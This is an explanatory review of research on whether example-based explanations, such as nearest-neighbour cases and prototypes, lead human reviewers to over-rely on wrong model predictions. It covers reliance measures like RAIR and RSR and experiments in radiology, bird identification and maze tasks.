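# Do example-based explanations make human reviewers over-trust wrong model outputs?

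## What do reviewers see, and how is over-trust measured?

An example-based explanation is one or more past cases, similar to the case under review, that a system displays to account for a model's prediction. Suppose a radiologist is judging a new chest X-ray, the query case, and the model predicts pneumonia. Beside the prediction, the system shows an earlier patient's X-ray, captioned with that patient's confirmed diagnosis, also pneumonia. This older X-ray is the explanation. If the two X-rays look alike in the ways that matter for pneumonia, the prediction gains some support, but otherwise the radiologist has a reason to doubt it.

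But a radiologist who would have read the new X-ray as clear may also accept the model's wrong diagnosis because the older X-ray, a confirmed case of pneumonia, looks like evidence for it. Researchers have tested which of the two happens, with lay participants and with doctors. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing how the system selects the older X-ray and what counts as over-trust in an experiment.

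### How a system finds a similar case

To compare images, the system first uses a neural network to turn each one into a list of numbers, usually called a vector or an embedding. Because of how the network is trained, images with similar content tend to get similar lists. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) uses CLIP, a general-purpose encoder for pictures and text, to turn each chest X-ray into a list of 512 numbers. The system does this once for the whole archive and stores the lists. When a new X-ray arrives, the system encodes it with the same network and compares its list with the stored ones.

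The usual yardstick is cosine similarity. For a query list *q* and a stored list *x*, each with *d* numbers,

$$\cos(q,x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom divides out the length of each list, so only the direction matters. With lists of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. The highest possible value is 1, for lists that point the same way.

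Most systems divide every list by its length in advance, so the search itself requires only multiplying and adding. *Multi-task Cross-modal Learning for Chest X-ray Image Retrieval* (2026) gives a short algorithm that scales the query list, searches the database, and returns the *k* most similar entries with their scores and any information the archive holds about them, such as labels. On the radiologist's screen above, *k* is 1.

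This arithmetic does not guarantee that a close case is medically similar. *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* (2025) tested a network for CT scans by checking whether the top matches shared a label with the query. When the label was the organ in view, average precision over the top three matches was 0.932. When it was the type of lesion, precision over the top three was 0.595. The two tests used different data sets, so the gap is only indicative, but one would expect it if the network mainly picks up body parts. Designers' choices also affect which cases are listed. Both of the chest X-ray systems just described average an image's vector with that of its written report, so two X-rays can end up close together partly because two radiologists described them in similar words.

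A reader who sees only the resulting pair of films cannot tell which of these things made them similar. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products lists this as a common pitfall of explaining by example, since the criteria for similarity may not be meaningful to the user. *CheXtriev* (2026), another system for finding similar chest X-rays, partly addresses this by covering one anatomical region of the retrieved image at a time and recalculating the cosine similarity. A heat map shows how much the score falls for each region, and a sharp fall means that the region contributed heavily to the match.

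### Neighbours, prototypes and plain retrieval

The older X-ray in the opening example is a nearest neighbour, the stored case closest to the query case by the model's own measure of similarity. The system picks it after the model has made its prediction, so it doesn't affect that prediction. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) class such explanations as post hoc, meaning that a separate technique supplies them for a model too complex to inspect directly. Their participants saw two similar training cases beside each prediction, along with the model's prediction and the true answer for each case. Reviewers need both to see that the model got a similar case wrong, which hints that it may be weak in that area.

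A neighbour can account for a prediction only if the similarity measure comes from the model that made the prediction. If a designer took the vectors from another network, such as CLIP, the screen would look the same. But the neighbour would then reflect how CLIP groups images, and would be poor evidence of how the diagnostic model reached its answer.

Instead of choosing examples by closeness, *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) used a method called Bayesian Teaching, which selects the training images most likely to help a person predict the model's decision. The model was a deep neural network for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped around it, and each example came with a heat map of the pixels that most affected the model's decision. Heat maps like these, and boxes drawn around part of an image, are feature-based explanations, which mark or score the parts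 of the input that influenced the prediction. Many experiments compare feature-based explanations with examples, and some, like this one, combine the two.

A prototype is a stored case, or part of one, chosen to represent a class. Some models compare each new case with prototypes as part of making a prediction, whereas a neighbour picked afterwards plays no part in it. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* describes one such model, MUP-Net, which learns a set of representative breast ultrasound cases and compares each new scan with them. The people reading the scans saw six prototypes for each lesion, each with a score for how much it had contributed. For one lesion that the network rated as probably malignant, the malignant prototypes had far higher scores than the benign ones.

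Other systems use "prototype" more loosely and show a typical case of the predicted class, which may be the same picture for every patient who gets that prediction. *Proto-Caps*, which describes another prototype-based classifier for medical images, separates the two uses. Examples that represent a whole class explain the model in general, whereas the prototype closest to a given case explains one prediction. This matters to reviewers because a typical pneumonia image looks like pneumonia even if the case under review does not.

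Finally, a tool can leave out the prediction. Content-based image retrieval (CBIR) uses an image as the query to search an archive for similar cases with known diagnoses. *CheXtriev*, for example, takes an X-ray and retrieves similar ones. A reader cannot strictly over-rely on a prediction that isn't shown, but five retrieved X-rays that all carry a diagnosis of pneumonia effectively amount to one, and the reader may well follow it. Because the model gives no single answer to mark as right or wrong, researchers have to mark the retrieved examples instead, or compare readers' accuracy with and without the tool.

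### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Microsoft's guidance lists building user trust among the benefits of showing examples, but that is a benefit only if the model deserves the trust. Research on this question separates trust from reliance. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows older research on automation in treating trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the act of following the advice. A client may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option, or may trust the adviser in general and reject a particular suggestion.

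Researchers measure trust with questionnaires. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including one that the AI was trustworthy. They measured reliance from the answers people gave in the task. Of the two measures, only reliance bears on error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice at the right times. Twenty of them also collected ratings, such as confidence, trust or usefulness. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the ratings do not show whether reliance was appropriate, because a person may rate a system highly simply for agreeing with them.

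Researchers can therefore measure over-trust by counting instances of over-reliance, in which a reviewer accepts a wrong model output that they would otherwise have rejected. Over-reliance is closely related to automation bias, but that term refers to a tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, rather than to a countable event.

Over-trust is harder to count than it looks, because a reviewer over-trusts only by accepting a wrong output they would otherwise have rejected. If a radiologist agrees with a model's wrong diagnosis of pneumonia, the output may have changed the radiologist's mind, or the radiologist may have thought it was pneumonia from the start. The outcome for the patient is the same, but the model caused harm only in the first case.

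### Two answers for every case

The standard solution is the judge-advisor design, which comes from research on how people use advice from other people. The reviewer is the judge, who makes the decision, and the model is the advisor. The reviewer first answers the case alone, then sees the model's prediction, with or without an explanation, and keeps or changes the answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a design like this, with two or more steps.

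Schemmer and colleagues ran the experiment with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their adviser was a support vector machine, a simple classifier by current standards, which was right 86 percent of the time. Participants classified a review and rated their confidence, then saw the classifier's prediction and did both again. Half of them also saw the influential words highlighted, so the experiment tested feature-based explanations. The two measures that came with it remain useful for studying example-based ones.

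The reviewer's first answer, the model's output and the reviewer's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. The table lists each pattern with two labels. One depends only on the model's output and the final answer, as in many earlier studies. The other, from Schemmer and colleagues, also depends on the first answer. The last column shows the counts for an imaginary reviewer who judges 12 cases.

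| First answer | Model | Final answer | Label from the final answer alone | Label using the first answer | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | 1 |
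| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | 4 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | 0 |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) concerns good advice. Of the cases where the reviewer was first wrong and the model right, it is the share in which the reviewer switched to the right answer:

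$$\mathrm{RAIR}=\frac{\text{first wrong, model right, final right}}{\text{first wrong, model right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) concerns bad advice. Of the cases where the reviewer was first right and the model wrong, it is the share in which the reviewer kept the right answer:

$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{\text{first right, model wrong, final right}}{\text{first right, model wrong}}$$

In the example, the model is right on 7 of the 12 cases. The reviewer starts out wrong on 3 of those 7 and switches to the model's answer on 2, so RAIR is 2/3 (0.67). The model is wrong on the other 5 cases. The reviewer starts out right on 4 of these and keeps that answer on 3, so RSR is 3/4 (0.75). In the remaining 1 of those 4 cases, the reviewer gave up the right answer, which is over-reliance.

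A study that recorded only final answers would report a higher over-reliance rate from the same data, 40 percent, because the reviewer ends up agreeing with the model on 2 of its 5 errors. But the reviewer had already made one of those two errors in their first answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve this, because only some of a model's errors follow a pattern that a person can learn to recognise. Others are random and leave no visible trace in the case, so an explanation cannot help with them. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate overall only if the reviewer with the model does better than either would alone. The imaginary reviewer narrowly meets this standard, with 9 right answers out of 12 after seeing the advice, compared with 8 before it and 7 for the model.

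RAIR and RSR have to be read together, since a reviewer who adopts every prediction gets a RAIR of 100 percent and an RSR of 0, and one who ignores the model gets the reverse. In the hotel experiment, the highlighted words raised RAIR from about 30 to 39 percent, while RSR stayed roughly the same. A single overall score could not have shown that only one of them changed much.

### What the measures leave out

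Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four patterns in which reviewer and model initially agree. They reason that when a person gives the model's answer both before and after seeing it, an observer can't tell whether the person relied on the model or on themselves. This is reasonable as a definition, but it leaves out some cases in which an example exposes an error. Suppose reviewer and model both wrongly see pneumonia, and a retrieved X-ray leads the reviewer to notice the mistake. RSR doesn't count this correction. It shows up only in a simpler measure, the reviewer's accuracy on all the cases the model got wrong.

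Medicine complicates the measurement because a diagnosis is seldom a choice between two answers. If a patient has a tumour, a radiologist who first suspects heart failure and then adopts the model's diagnosis of pneumonia has moved from one wrong answer to another under the model's influence. The eight patterns group this case with those in which the reviewer and the model agreed from the start. The scheme fits models that write text even less well. Raees and Papangelis point out that such output often has no single correct version, and that measures of reliance for it are largely missing. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues more broadly that studies of trust and reliance miss other kinds of value that AI can have for clinicians. That is a good reason not to judge a whole product by its RSR, but it doesn't affect the narrower question about wrong outputs.

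The main alternative to RAIR and RSR comes from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. They start from the idea of technological dominance, meaning the influence that an AI system exerts on human judgement, and divide it into a harmful part, automation bias, and a helpful part, algorithm appreciation. Where Schemmer and colleagues use shares, they use odds ratios, which Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, write out next to RAIR and RSR. Let *D* be the number of cases in which the reviewer gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one, *B* the number in which the reviewer kept the right answer against the model, and *N* the number of all cases. Then

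$$\text{automation bias}=\frac{D}{N-D}\times\frac{N-B}{B}$$

For the imaginary reviewer, *D* is 1, *B* is 3 and *N* is 12, which gives 1/11 × 9/3, or 0.27. A value above 1 would mean that the reviewer gave way to wrong advice more often than not. A matching ratio for correct advice compares the cases where the reviewer kept a wrong answer with those where the reviewer accepted the correction. For this reviewer it is 1/11 × 10/2, or 0.45.

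Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), largely the same researchers, argue in *Under what influence* that the odds ratio is better than RSR because it is more natural to interpret and because it uses all *N* cases rather than only a few, which should make the estimate less uncertain. Neither point is convincing. They write that the ratio equals 1 when RSR is 0, but by their own formula it equals 1 when *D* and *B* are equal, which is when RSR is 0.5. At an RSR of 0, the formula divides by zero. The extra cases also carry no information about how the reviewer treats bad advice. Adding 88 cases on which reviewer and model agree and are right moves the imaginary reviewer's ratio from 0.27 to 0.33, even though the reviewer's responses to wrong predictions are unchanged, while RSR stays at 0.75. RSR is therefore safer for comparing studies in which the model is wrong at different rates, and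 working with this literature mostly means making such comparisons.

### Which comparison answers the question

An RSR of 0.75 is not enough to judge whether examples helped. Researchers also need a second group of reviewers who see the same predictions on the same cases without the examples, so that they can compare the two groups on the cases where the model is wrong. Suppose reviewers who see examples give up 40 percent of their right answers when the model contradicts them. The examples have increased over-reliance if reviewers who see only the prediction give up 25 percent, and reduced it if those reviewers give up 55 percent.

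Many studies have no group that sees the model's prediction without an explanation. Some compare reviewers who see a prediction with examples to reviewers who have no model. If the first group does worse on cases the model gets wrong, the prediction alone may be responsible, and the examples may have reduced or increased the harm. Other studies compare examples only with heat maps, which can show which of the two is worse but not whether either is worse than no explanation.

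Overall accuracy is no substitute for measuring agreement with wrong outputs, even with both groups in place. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and adding examples raises readers' agreement with its correct predictions from 80 to 85 percent and with its wrong ones from 40 to 60 percent. Readers now accept six of the ten wrong outputs instead of four, yet their accuracy rises from 78 to 80.5 percent because correct predictions are so much more common. An explanation that makes people suspicious of everything has the opposite problem: it lowers over-reliance but also makes them reject good advice. A study should therefore also report what happened on the model's correct cases.

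Leaving out the first answer weakens a study less than leaving out a comparison group, as long as the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Random assignment means that the two groups would have made about the same number of errors unaided, so a difference in how many wrong outputs they accept is still an effect of the examples. But without first answers, the study cannot show how much of the agreement with wrong outputs was persuasion and how much was coincidence, and researchers cannot calculate RAIR or RSR. Asking for a first answer can also change how people respond to the model. Someone who has just committed to a diagnosis may defend it, or may have looked harder at the image than they would have with a prediction already on the screen. Results from two-step experiments may therefore understate over-reliance in a clinic where the model's output is visible from the start.

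The most common weakness is probably a shortage of cases in which the model is wrong. RSR counts only those that the reviewer initially got right, and an accurate model produces few of these. The imaginary reviewer's 0.75 comes from three out of four decisions, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.99. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in RSR from 0.75 to 0.65, a study needs roughly 330 such decisions in each group, and more because decisions by the same person resemble each other. If each reader sees ten cases, the model is wrong on two, and readers are initially right on 60 percent of those, 330 decisions require about 275 readers per group. Few studies can recruit that many radiologists. A small study that finds no significant difference on wrong cases may well have missed a real one.

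Researchers can get around this by choosing the cases. Schemmer and colleagues picked 16 hotel reviews, 8 of which the classifier got wrong, although its overall accuracy was 86 percent. This makes RSR far easier to estimate, but it also means that participants see a classifier that is right only half the time. Their participants received no feedback during the main task, which would have made the errors harder to notice. Participants who do notice them may trust the classifier less than they would in normal use, and the study will then underestimate over-reliance. The choice of participants also affects the results. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often crowd workers, and about half of the studies listed this as a limitation.

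## Why might similar examples hide an error or expose it?

Suppose a model wrongly labels a clear chest X-ray as pneumonia, and the system shows the radiologist the most similar X-rays in its archive. The part of the archive that the system searched affects how much the radiologist can learn from them. Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* against explaining predictions by similar cases, and lists three ways to search. The system can find every case within a fixed distance of the query case and report how many have each label, take the few closest cases whatever their labels, or take the few closest cases with one particular label. In experiments with images, that label is usually the one the model predicted.

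### Neighbours from one class or from all

Suppose a model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia from a clear X-ray. If the system searches only pneumonia cases for similar examples, every X-ray it shows will be labelled pneumonia, whether the model is right or wrong. These examples are also not a fair sample of pneumonia, because the system picks the cases that look most like the clear X-ray, perhaps because the infection was faint. A larger archive can make this worse, since it may contain an even closer match. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes neighbours from the predicted class as often "deceivingly similar" to the query image. It cites an earlier experiment in which people who saw such neighbours accepted 81.5 percent of a classifier's wrong bird labels.

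When the search for similar examples covers all classes, their labels can disagree with the prediction. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses this disagreement as an automatic check. At each layer of a neural network, the method finds the training cases closest to the query and counts those whose labels differ from the prediction. A higher count means weaker support for the prediction. On distorted images and images of kinds absent from the training data, the support score fell below 10 percent, while the network's own confidence was 20 to 50 percent. More recently, *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses the labels of the ten nearest neighbours to study false alarms from a model that looks for security flaws in software.

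People can also read the labels of the similar examples. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a display for heartbeat recordings in which 30 neighbours are labelled as an abnormal early beat and 20 as normal. A clinician might study one part of the wave and decide that the abnormal label fits, or might conclude that the recording is ambiguous and order more tests.

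### How much the labels can tell a reviewer

A calculation with invented numbers shows what disagreement is worth. A model is right on 80 percent of cases, and the system shows three neighbours from the whole archive. All three agree with the model in 90 percent of the cases it gets right and in 50 percent of those it gets wrong. Out of 100 cases, this gives:

| Neighbours' labels | Model right | Model wrong | Chance that the model is right |
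|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree with the model | 72 | 10 | 72/82, or 88% |
| At least one disagrees | 8 | 10 | 8/18, or 44% |
| All cases | 80 | 20 | 80/100, or 80% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds. Before looking at the neighbours, the odds that the model is right are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The reviewer multiplies them by how much more often agreement occurs when the model is right than when it is wrong:

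$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agree})}=\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.9}{0.5}=7.2$$

Odds of 7.2 to 1 are an 88 percent chance. Disagreement multiplies the prior odds by 0.1/0.5, giving 0.8 to 1, or 44 percent.

The display exposes ten of the twenty wrong predictions with a warning, but the other ten come with three agreeing neighbours, which give a reviewer good reason to trust them more than before. A reviewer who accepts predictions only when the neighbours agree, and rejects the rest, will judge 82 of the 100 correctly, against 80 for one who accepts everything. The first reviewer accepts 10 wrong predictions instead of 20, but also rejects 8 correct ones.

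If the neighbours come only from the predicted class, their labels always match the prediction, whether the model is right or wrong. The multiplier is therefore 1/1, and the chance that the model is right stays at 80 percent. A reviewer who counts three matching labels as three pieces of support is over-trusting the model.

Removing the filter may help less than it does with the invented numbers. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, searched all classes using the last layer of two image classifiers. The nearest neighbour's label matched the classifier's prediction for 99.8 percent of handwritten digits and 88.1 percent of small colour photographs. A reviewer would see a mismatch for about two digits in a thousand. This is expected, because by the last layer a network that misclassifies an image has usually placed it among members of the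 wrong class. Searching an earlier layer produces more mismatches, but many are noise. In the first layer of the photograph classifier, labels matched only 32.8 percent of the time, too rarely for a mismatch to be a useful warning.

### What the pictures can add

Even when the labels of similar examples carry no information, a reviewer can notice that the examples don't look like the input. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay participants and ResNet-34, an image classifier that was right about 73 percent of the time. Participants judged whether its label for a picture was correct. One group saw the label and the classifier's confidence score, and another also saw the three nearest images from the predicted class. For everyday objects, accuracy was higher with the images, at 76.08 percent against 72.44 without them. For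 dog breeds, it was lower, at 57.20 percent against 61.71. Most people know what everyday objects look like and can spot a mismatch, but someone who can't tell two breeds apart sees only similar dogs. Comparing the images therefore seems to help reviewers who already know which differences matter.

One remedy is to show examples from several likely classes. In the *PCNN* experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave 33 lay participants five bird photographs from the predicted species, and gave another 27 one photograph from each of the five species the classifier thought most likely. The labels in the second display are also fixed in advance, since there are always five different ones, but the viewer can check whether another species matches better. Participants who saw five species rejected 49.31 percent of wrong labels, compared with 22.28 percent for those who saw only one. They also accepted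 fewer correct labels, 79.78 percent compared with 90.99 percent.

The five-species display raised people's average accuracy from 54.55 to 64.58 percent, but about half of the labels in the test were wrong, whereas the classifier's real accuracy was 88.59 percent. If people kept accepting and rejecting at the same rates with the classifier at its real accuracy, the five-species display would lower their accuracy from about 83 to 76 percent. The two displays give equal accuracy when the classifier is right about 71 percent of the time. Above that, showing rival species is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong label does more harm than rejecting a correct one, as it often does in medicine. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) instead keeps to the predicted class but picks more typical members of it.

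### Resemblance taken as proof

The way examples are selected explains why a wrong prediction can come with convincing images, but not why people find them convincing. Perhaps people treat a strong likeness as proof of the diagnosis. Doctors also relied on likeness before they used AI. *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (1991) reports three experiments in which residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders more accurately if they had already seen a similar case. A dissimilar case of the same disorder helped less, so the benefit did not come only from having the disorder in mind. Norman and Brooks estimate that similarity to one particular earlier case accounts for about 30 percent of diagnosis in dermatology.

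Diagnosing a case by its resemblance to an earlier one helps when both have the same diagnosis and should cause errors when they don't. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found errors in dermatology consistent with "unintended confusion with previous similar examples", including some by experts on slides that residents found fairly easy.

A label may also change what a reader sees. Norman and Brooks report that radiologists found about 50 percent more features on both normal and abnormal films when the films came with a history suggesting disease. If the caption "pneumonia" on a similar X-ray has the same effect, the radiologist may find signs of pneumonia in the clear X-ray, and the two will look more alike than they are.

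None of these studies involved a model, and the dermatology experiments relied on memory of an earlier case. A reviewer who sees both images on the screen should be less likely to confuse them, because they can compare them directly. The bird experiment fits the account, since participants who saw only the predicted species accepted 78 percent of wrong labels. But no group saw the label without photographs, so participants may have accepted the labels because they trusted the classifier rather than because the photographs looked similar.

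### Base rates and lopsided data

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) illustrates it with breast cancer screening. If 1 percent of women have cancer, and the test detects 80 percent of cancers and comes back negative for 90 percent of healthy women, only about 7 percent of those who test positive have cancer. A reviewer who sees that an image closely matches a confirmed case of a rare disease could make the same mistake, because the two images don't show how rare the disease is.

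However, neglecting a base rate can also make a reviewer trust the model too little. In the worked example, the base rate is the model's 80 percent accuracy. A reviewer who ignored it and started from even odds would put the chance that the model is right at 64 percent instead of 88 when the neighbours agree, and at 17 percent instead of 44 when they don't. Base-rate neglect can explain over-trust only when the neglected fact counts against the prediction, as the rarity of a disease counts against a diagnosis of it.

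Von Felten and colleagues tested how the tendency interacts with a biased model. They told 46 lay participants that dengue was very rare, then asked them to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. Participants received advice from two random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on data that were about 90 percent dengue. Participants judged 60 cases with each model, answering before and after they saw its advice. Each model was wrong on half of the cases.

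RAIR was 0.12 with the lopsided model and 0.55 with the balanced one. RSR was higher with the lopsided model, at 0.75 against 0.58, so participants gave up fewer right answers. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the skew and stopped following the advice. Yet the lopsided advice still pushed final answers towards dengue, and over the trials the answers participants gave before seeing the advice also drifted towards dengue. RSR misses this drift because it excludes cases where a participant wrongly answers dengue before the model does.

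It is less clear how much of this was base-rate neglect. In the balanced condition the three diseases were equally common, so the rarity participants had read about was a poor guide to the cases they saw. The experiment also showed no similar cases, but it is relevant to them because an archive can be as imbalanced as a training set. If 90 percent of stored cases have one label, three cases picked at random will all have it 73 percent of the time, so three neighbours that share the common label are weak support for predicting it.

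### The cost of checking

A reviewer could correct for both a misleading similarity and a neglected base rate by thinking more carefully. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, a 2020 review, describes diagnosis as fast pattern recognition that proposes an answer, followed by slower reasoning that verifies it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people decide whether to do the slower checking by weighing its effort against its benefits, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking take sufficiently less effort than doing the task unaided.

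In five studies, 731 people recruited online had to find the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The highlighted path reduced acceptance of wrong answers in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. A written list of turns, which is tedious to follow, was no better than no explanation. When the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze, instead of 1 cent, also reduced over-reliance.

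Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected an effect in the medium mazes, and later suggested that these may not have been hard enough. Their account would be hard to refute if any missing effect could be attributed to unmeasured effort. Their last study partly addresses this problem by measuring effort in money. People gave up more pay for a highlighted path when the maze was harder, and more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

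The mazes did not involve similar cases. Anyone can check a maze path by following it to see whether it crosses a wall, but comparing two X-rays takes much of the skill needed to read one. On this account, a neighbour should therefore save the radiologist little effort and do little to reduce over-reliance. If the system takes neighbours only from the predicted class, even a careful comparison cannot reveal a better match in another class. A bonus would make people look harder, but it would not show them that match. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that some explanations, including contrastive examples, may not let users determine whether a prediction is true.

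Recent work with language models supports this. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers against a document. Those who also received an explanation written by a language model relied on the answers more and were worse at detecting errors. The paper speculates that people may accept an easy answer when checking is difficult. *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026) proposes scoring justifications by whether they help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The invented neighbours would pass such a test only because they agree more often when the model is right.

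### Do the neighbours describe the decision?

Dodge's more basic objection is that an explanation citing neighbours misdescribes how a model works unless the model actually makes predictions by comparing cases with their neighbours. Distance is also an unreliable guide, because a small difference between two cases may change the prediction in one region of the data and be irrelevant in another. For 16 percent of test cases in Dodge's earlier work on predicting reoffending, the explanation contradicted itself because fewer than half of the people with identical records had the predicted outcome.

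Yadav and Chaudhuri tested whether a test image's nearest neighbours in the training data caused the network's prediction by deleting them and retraining the network. For the colour photographs, deleting one neighbour changed 21.2 percent of predictions, and deleting twenty changed 19.5 percent. If the neighbours caused the predictions, deleting more of them should have had a larger effect. Some of the changes may come from retraining alone, since the researchers had no comparison in which they retrained without deleting anything.

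The objection is sound as a point about explaining the model, but a neighbour can help a reviewer catch an error even if it did not cause that error. The worked example requires only that the neighbours agree with the model more often when it is right, not that the model used them. Dodge counts self-contradicting explanations as a failure, but they could be a useful warning to a reviewer if they occur more often when the prediction is wrong. Dodge also complains that a similar case falls short of proof, but this matters little, because evidence that lowers the chance of a correct prediction from 80 to 44 percent is a good reason to look again.

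Other researchers answer the objection by building models that do decide by comparison. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with prototypes taken from training images. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, it gave a similarity score of 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a Brewer's sparrow's head. The model chooses a species from a weighted sum of these scores, so the comparisons it shows are part of the decision.

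Viewers may still misunderstand the examples. *This looks like what* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype-based models, points out that a similarity score does not show whether the model matched colour, shape or texture. It describes a related model that gave scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to prototypes that may look quite unlike the bird to a person. *ProtoSSL* (2026) asked seven final-year medical students to judge prototypes for heart recordings and concludes that better classification does not necessarily produce prototypes that people prefer.

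Even a faithful comparison can hide an error. When ProtoPNet picks the wrong species, that species' prototypes have scored highly. A screen that lists only those prototypes, like a search limited to the predicted class, shows the viewer only evidence for the wrong answer. The viewer also needs to see the runners-up, which the breast ultrasound system MUP-Net shows.

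## Do people accept more wrong answers when examples are shown?

Experiments that compare examples with other explanations, or with none, have produced conflicting results. In a bird-naming experiment, people who saw examples gave up more of their correct answers than people who saw only the model's prediction. In another experiment, on incomes and biographies, people gave up fewer correct answers with examples than with feature-based explanations. Both experiments recorded answers before and after people saw the model's advice, so the cases where the model was wrong can be examined separately from final accuracy.

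### Naming birds with and without examples

Casolin and colleagues ran the bird experiment in 2024 with 274 people: 133 psychology students, 95 crowd workers and 46 others recruited in person at a university. Each person named the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of every species. They answered alone, then saw an image classifier's suggestion and answered again. The classifier was right on 7 of the 12 photographs, or 58 percent, a rate the researchers set to match people's accuracy in pilot tests. Participants knew only that the AI was about as accurate as an average person, and got no feedback on their answers until the end.

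The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw only the suggestion. The features group also saw which pixels had contributed to it, according to SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the parts of the input. The examples group instead saw the two training photographs closest to the query photograph in the classifier's last convolutional layer, without captions. The fourth group saw the same two photographs with SHAP highlighting.

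| What people saw | RSR | RAIR | Right at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 88.8% | 41.1% | 59.7% | 66.9% |
| Features | 83.7% | 33.1% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| Examples | 79.3% | 49.0% | 58.1% | 65.4% |
| Examples with features | 72.7% | 50.4% | 57.8% | 63.4% |

People who saw only the suggestion gave up about 11 percent of their right answers when the classifier contradicted them. Those who also saw examples gave up about 21 percent, and those who saw both kinds of explanation gave up about 27 percent. But people who saw examples also accepted more of the corrections that were right. The example photographs seem to have made people more willing to follow the classifier, but no better at telling its right suggestions from its wrong ones.

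Final accuracy hardly differed between the groups, because the gains and losses from showing examples nearly cancel when the model is right 58 percent of the time. If the classifier had been right on 90 percent of cases, people had been right on 59 percent unaided, and RSR and RAIR had stayed as in the table, final accuracy would have been about 2 points higher with examples than with the suggestion alone. People shown examples would still have given up right answers for wrong suggestions almost twice as often.

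The evidence that examples lower RSR is weaker than it appears in the table. The analysis was exploratory, and the significant result pools the group that saw only examples with the group that saw both examples and features. Their pooled RSR was 1.0 to 24.6 points lower (95 percent interval) than that of the group that saw only the suggestion, and the group that saw both explanations contributes more to this gap. For examples alone, the gap is 9.5 points, and the published standard deviations imply a rough interval of 0 to 19 points before correcting for multiple comparisons. The difference in RSR between examples and features was not significant.

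The scoring may also explain part of the effect, though probably not all of it. Casolin and colleagues calculated RSR for each person and then averaged the scores. A person who was initially wrong on all five birds that the classifier got wrong had no right answer to keep, so their RSR was undefined. The researchers set undefined scores to 50 percent, which pulls both measures towards 50, and both moved in that direction in the groups with examples. For this alone to lower RSR from 88.8 to 79.3 percent, up to a quarter more of the examples group would have needed undefined scores, but the groups were about equally accurate at first.

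I would worry more about the choice of birds.

Everyone saw the same 12 bird photographs, so the intervals account for differences between people but not between photographs. One or two wrong suggestions shown with unusually persuasive examples could explain much of the effect.

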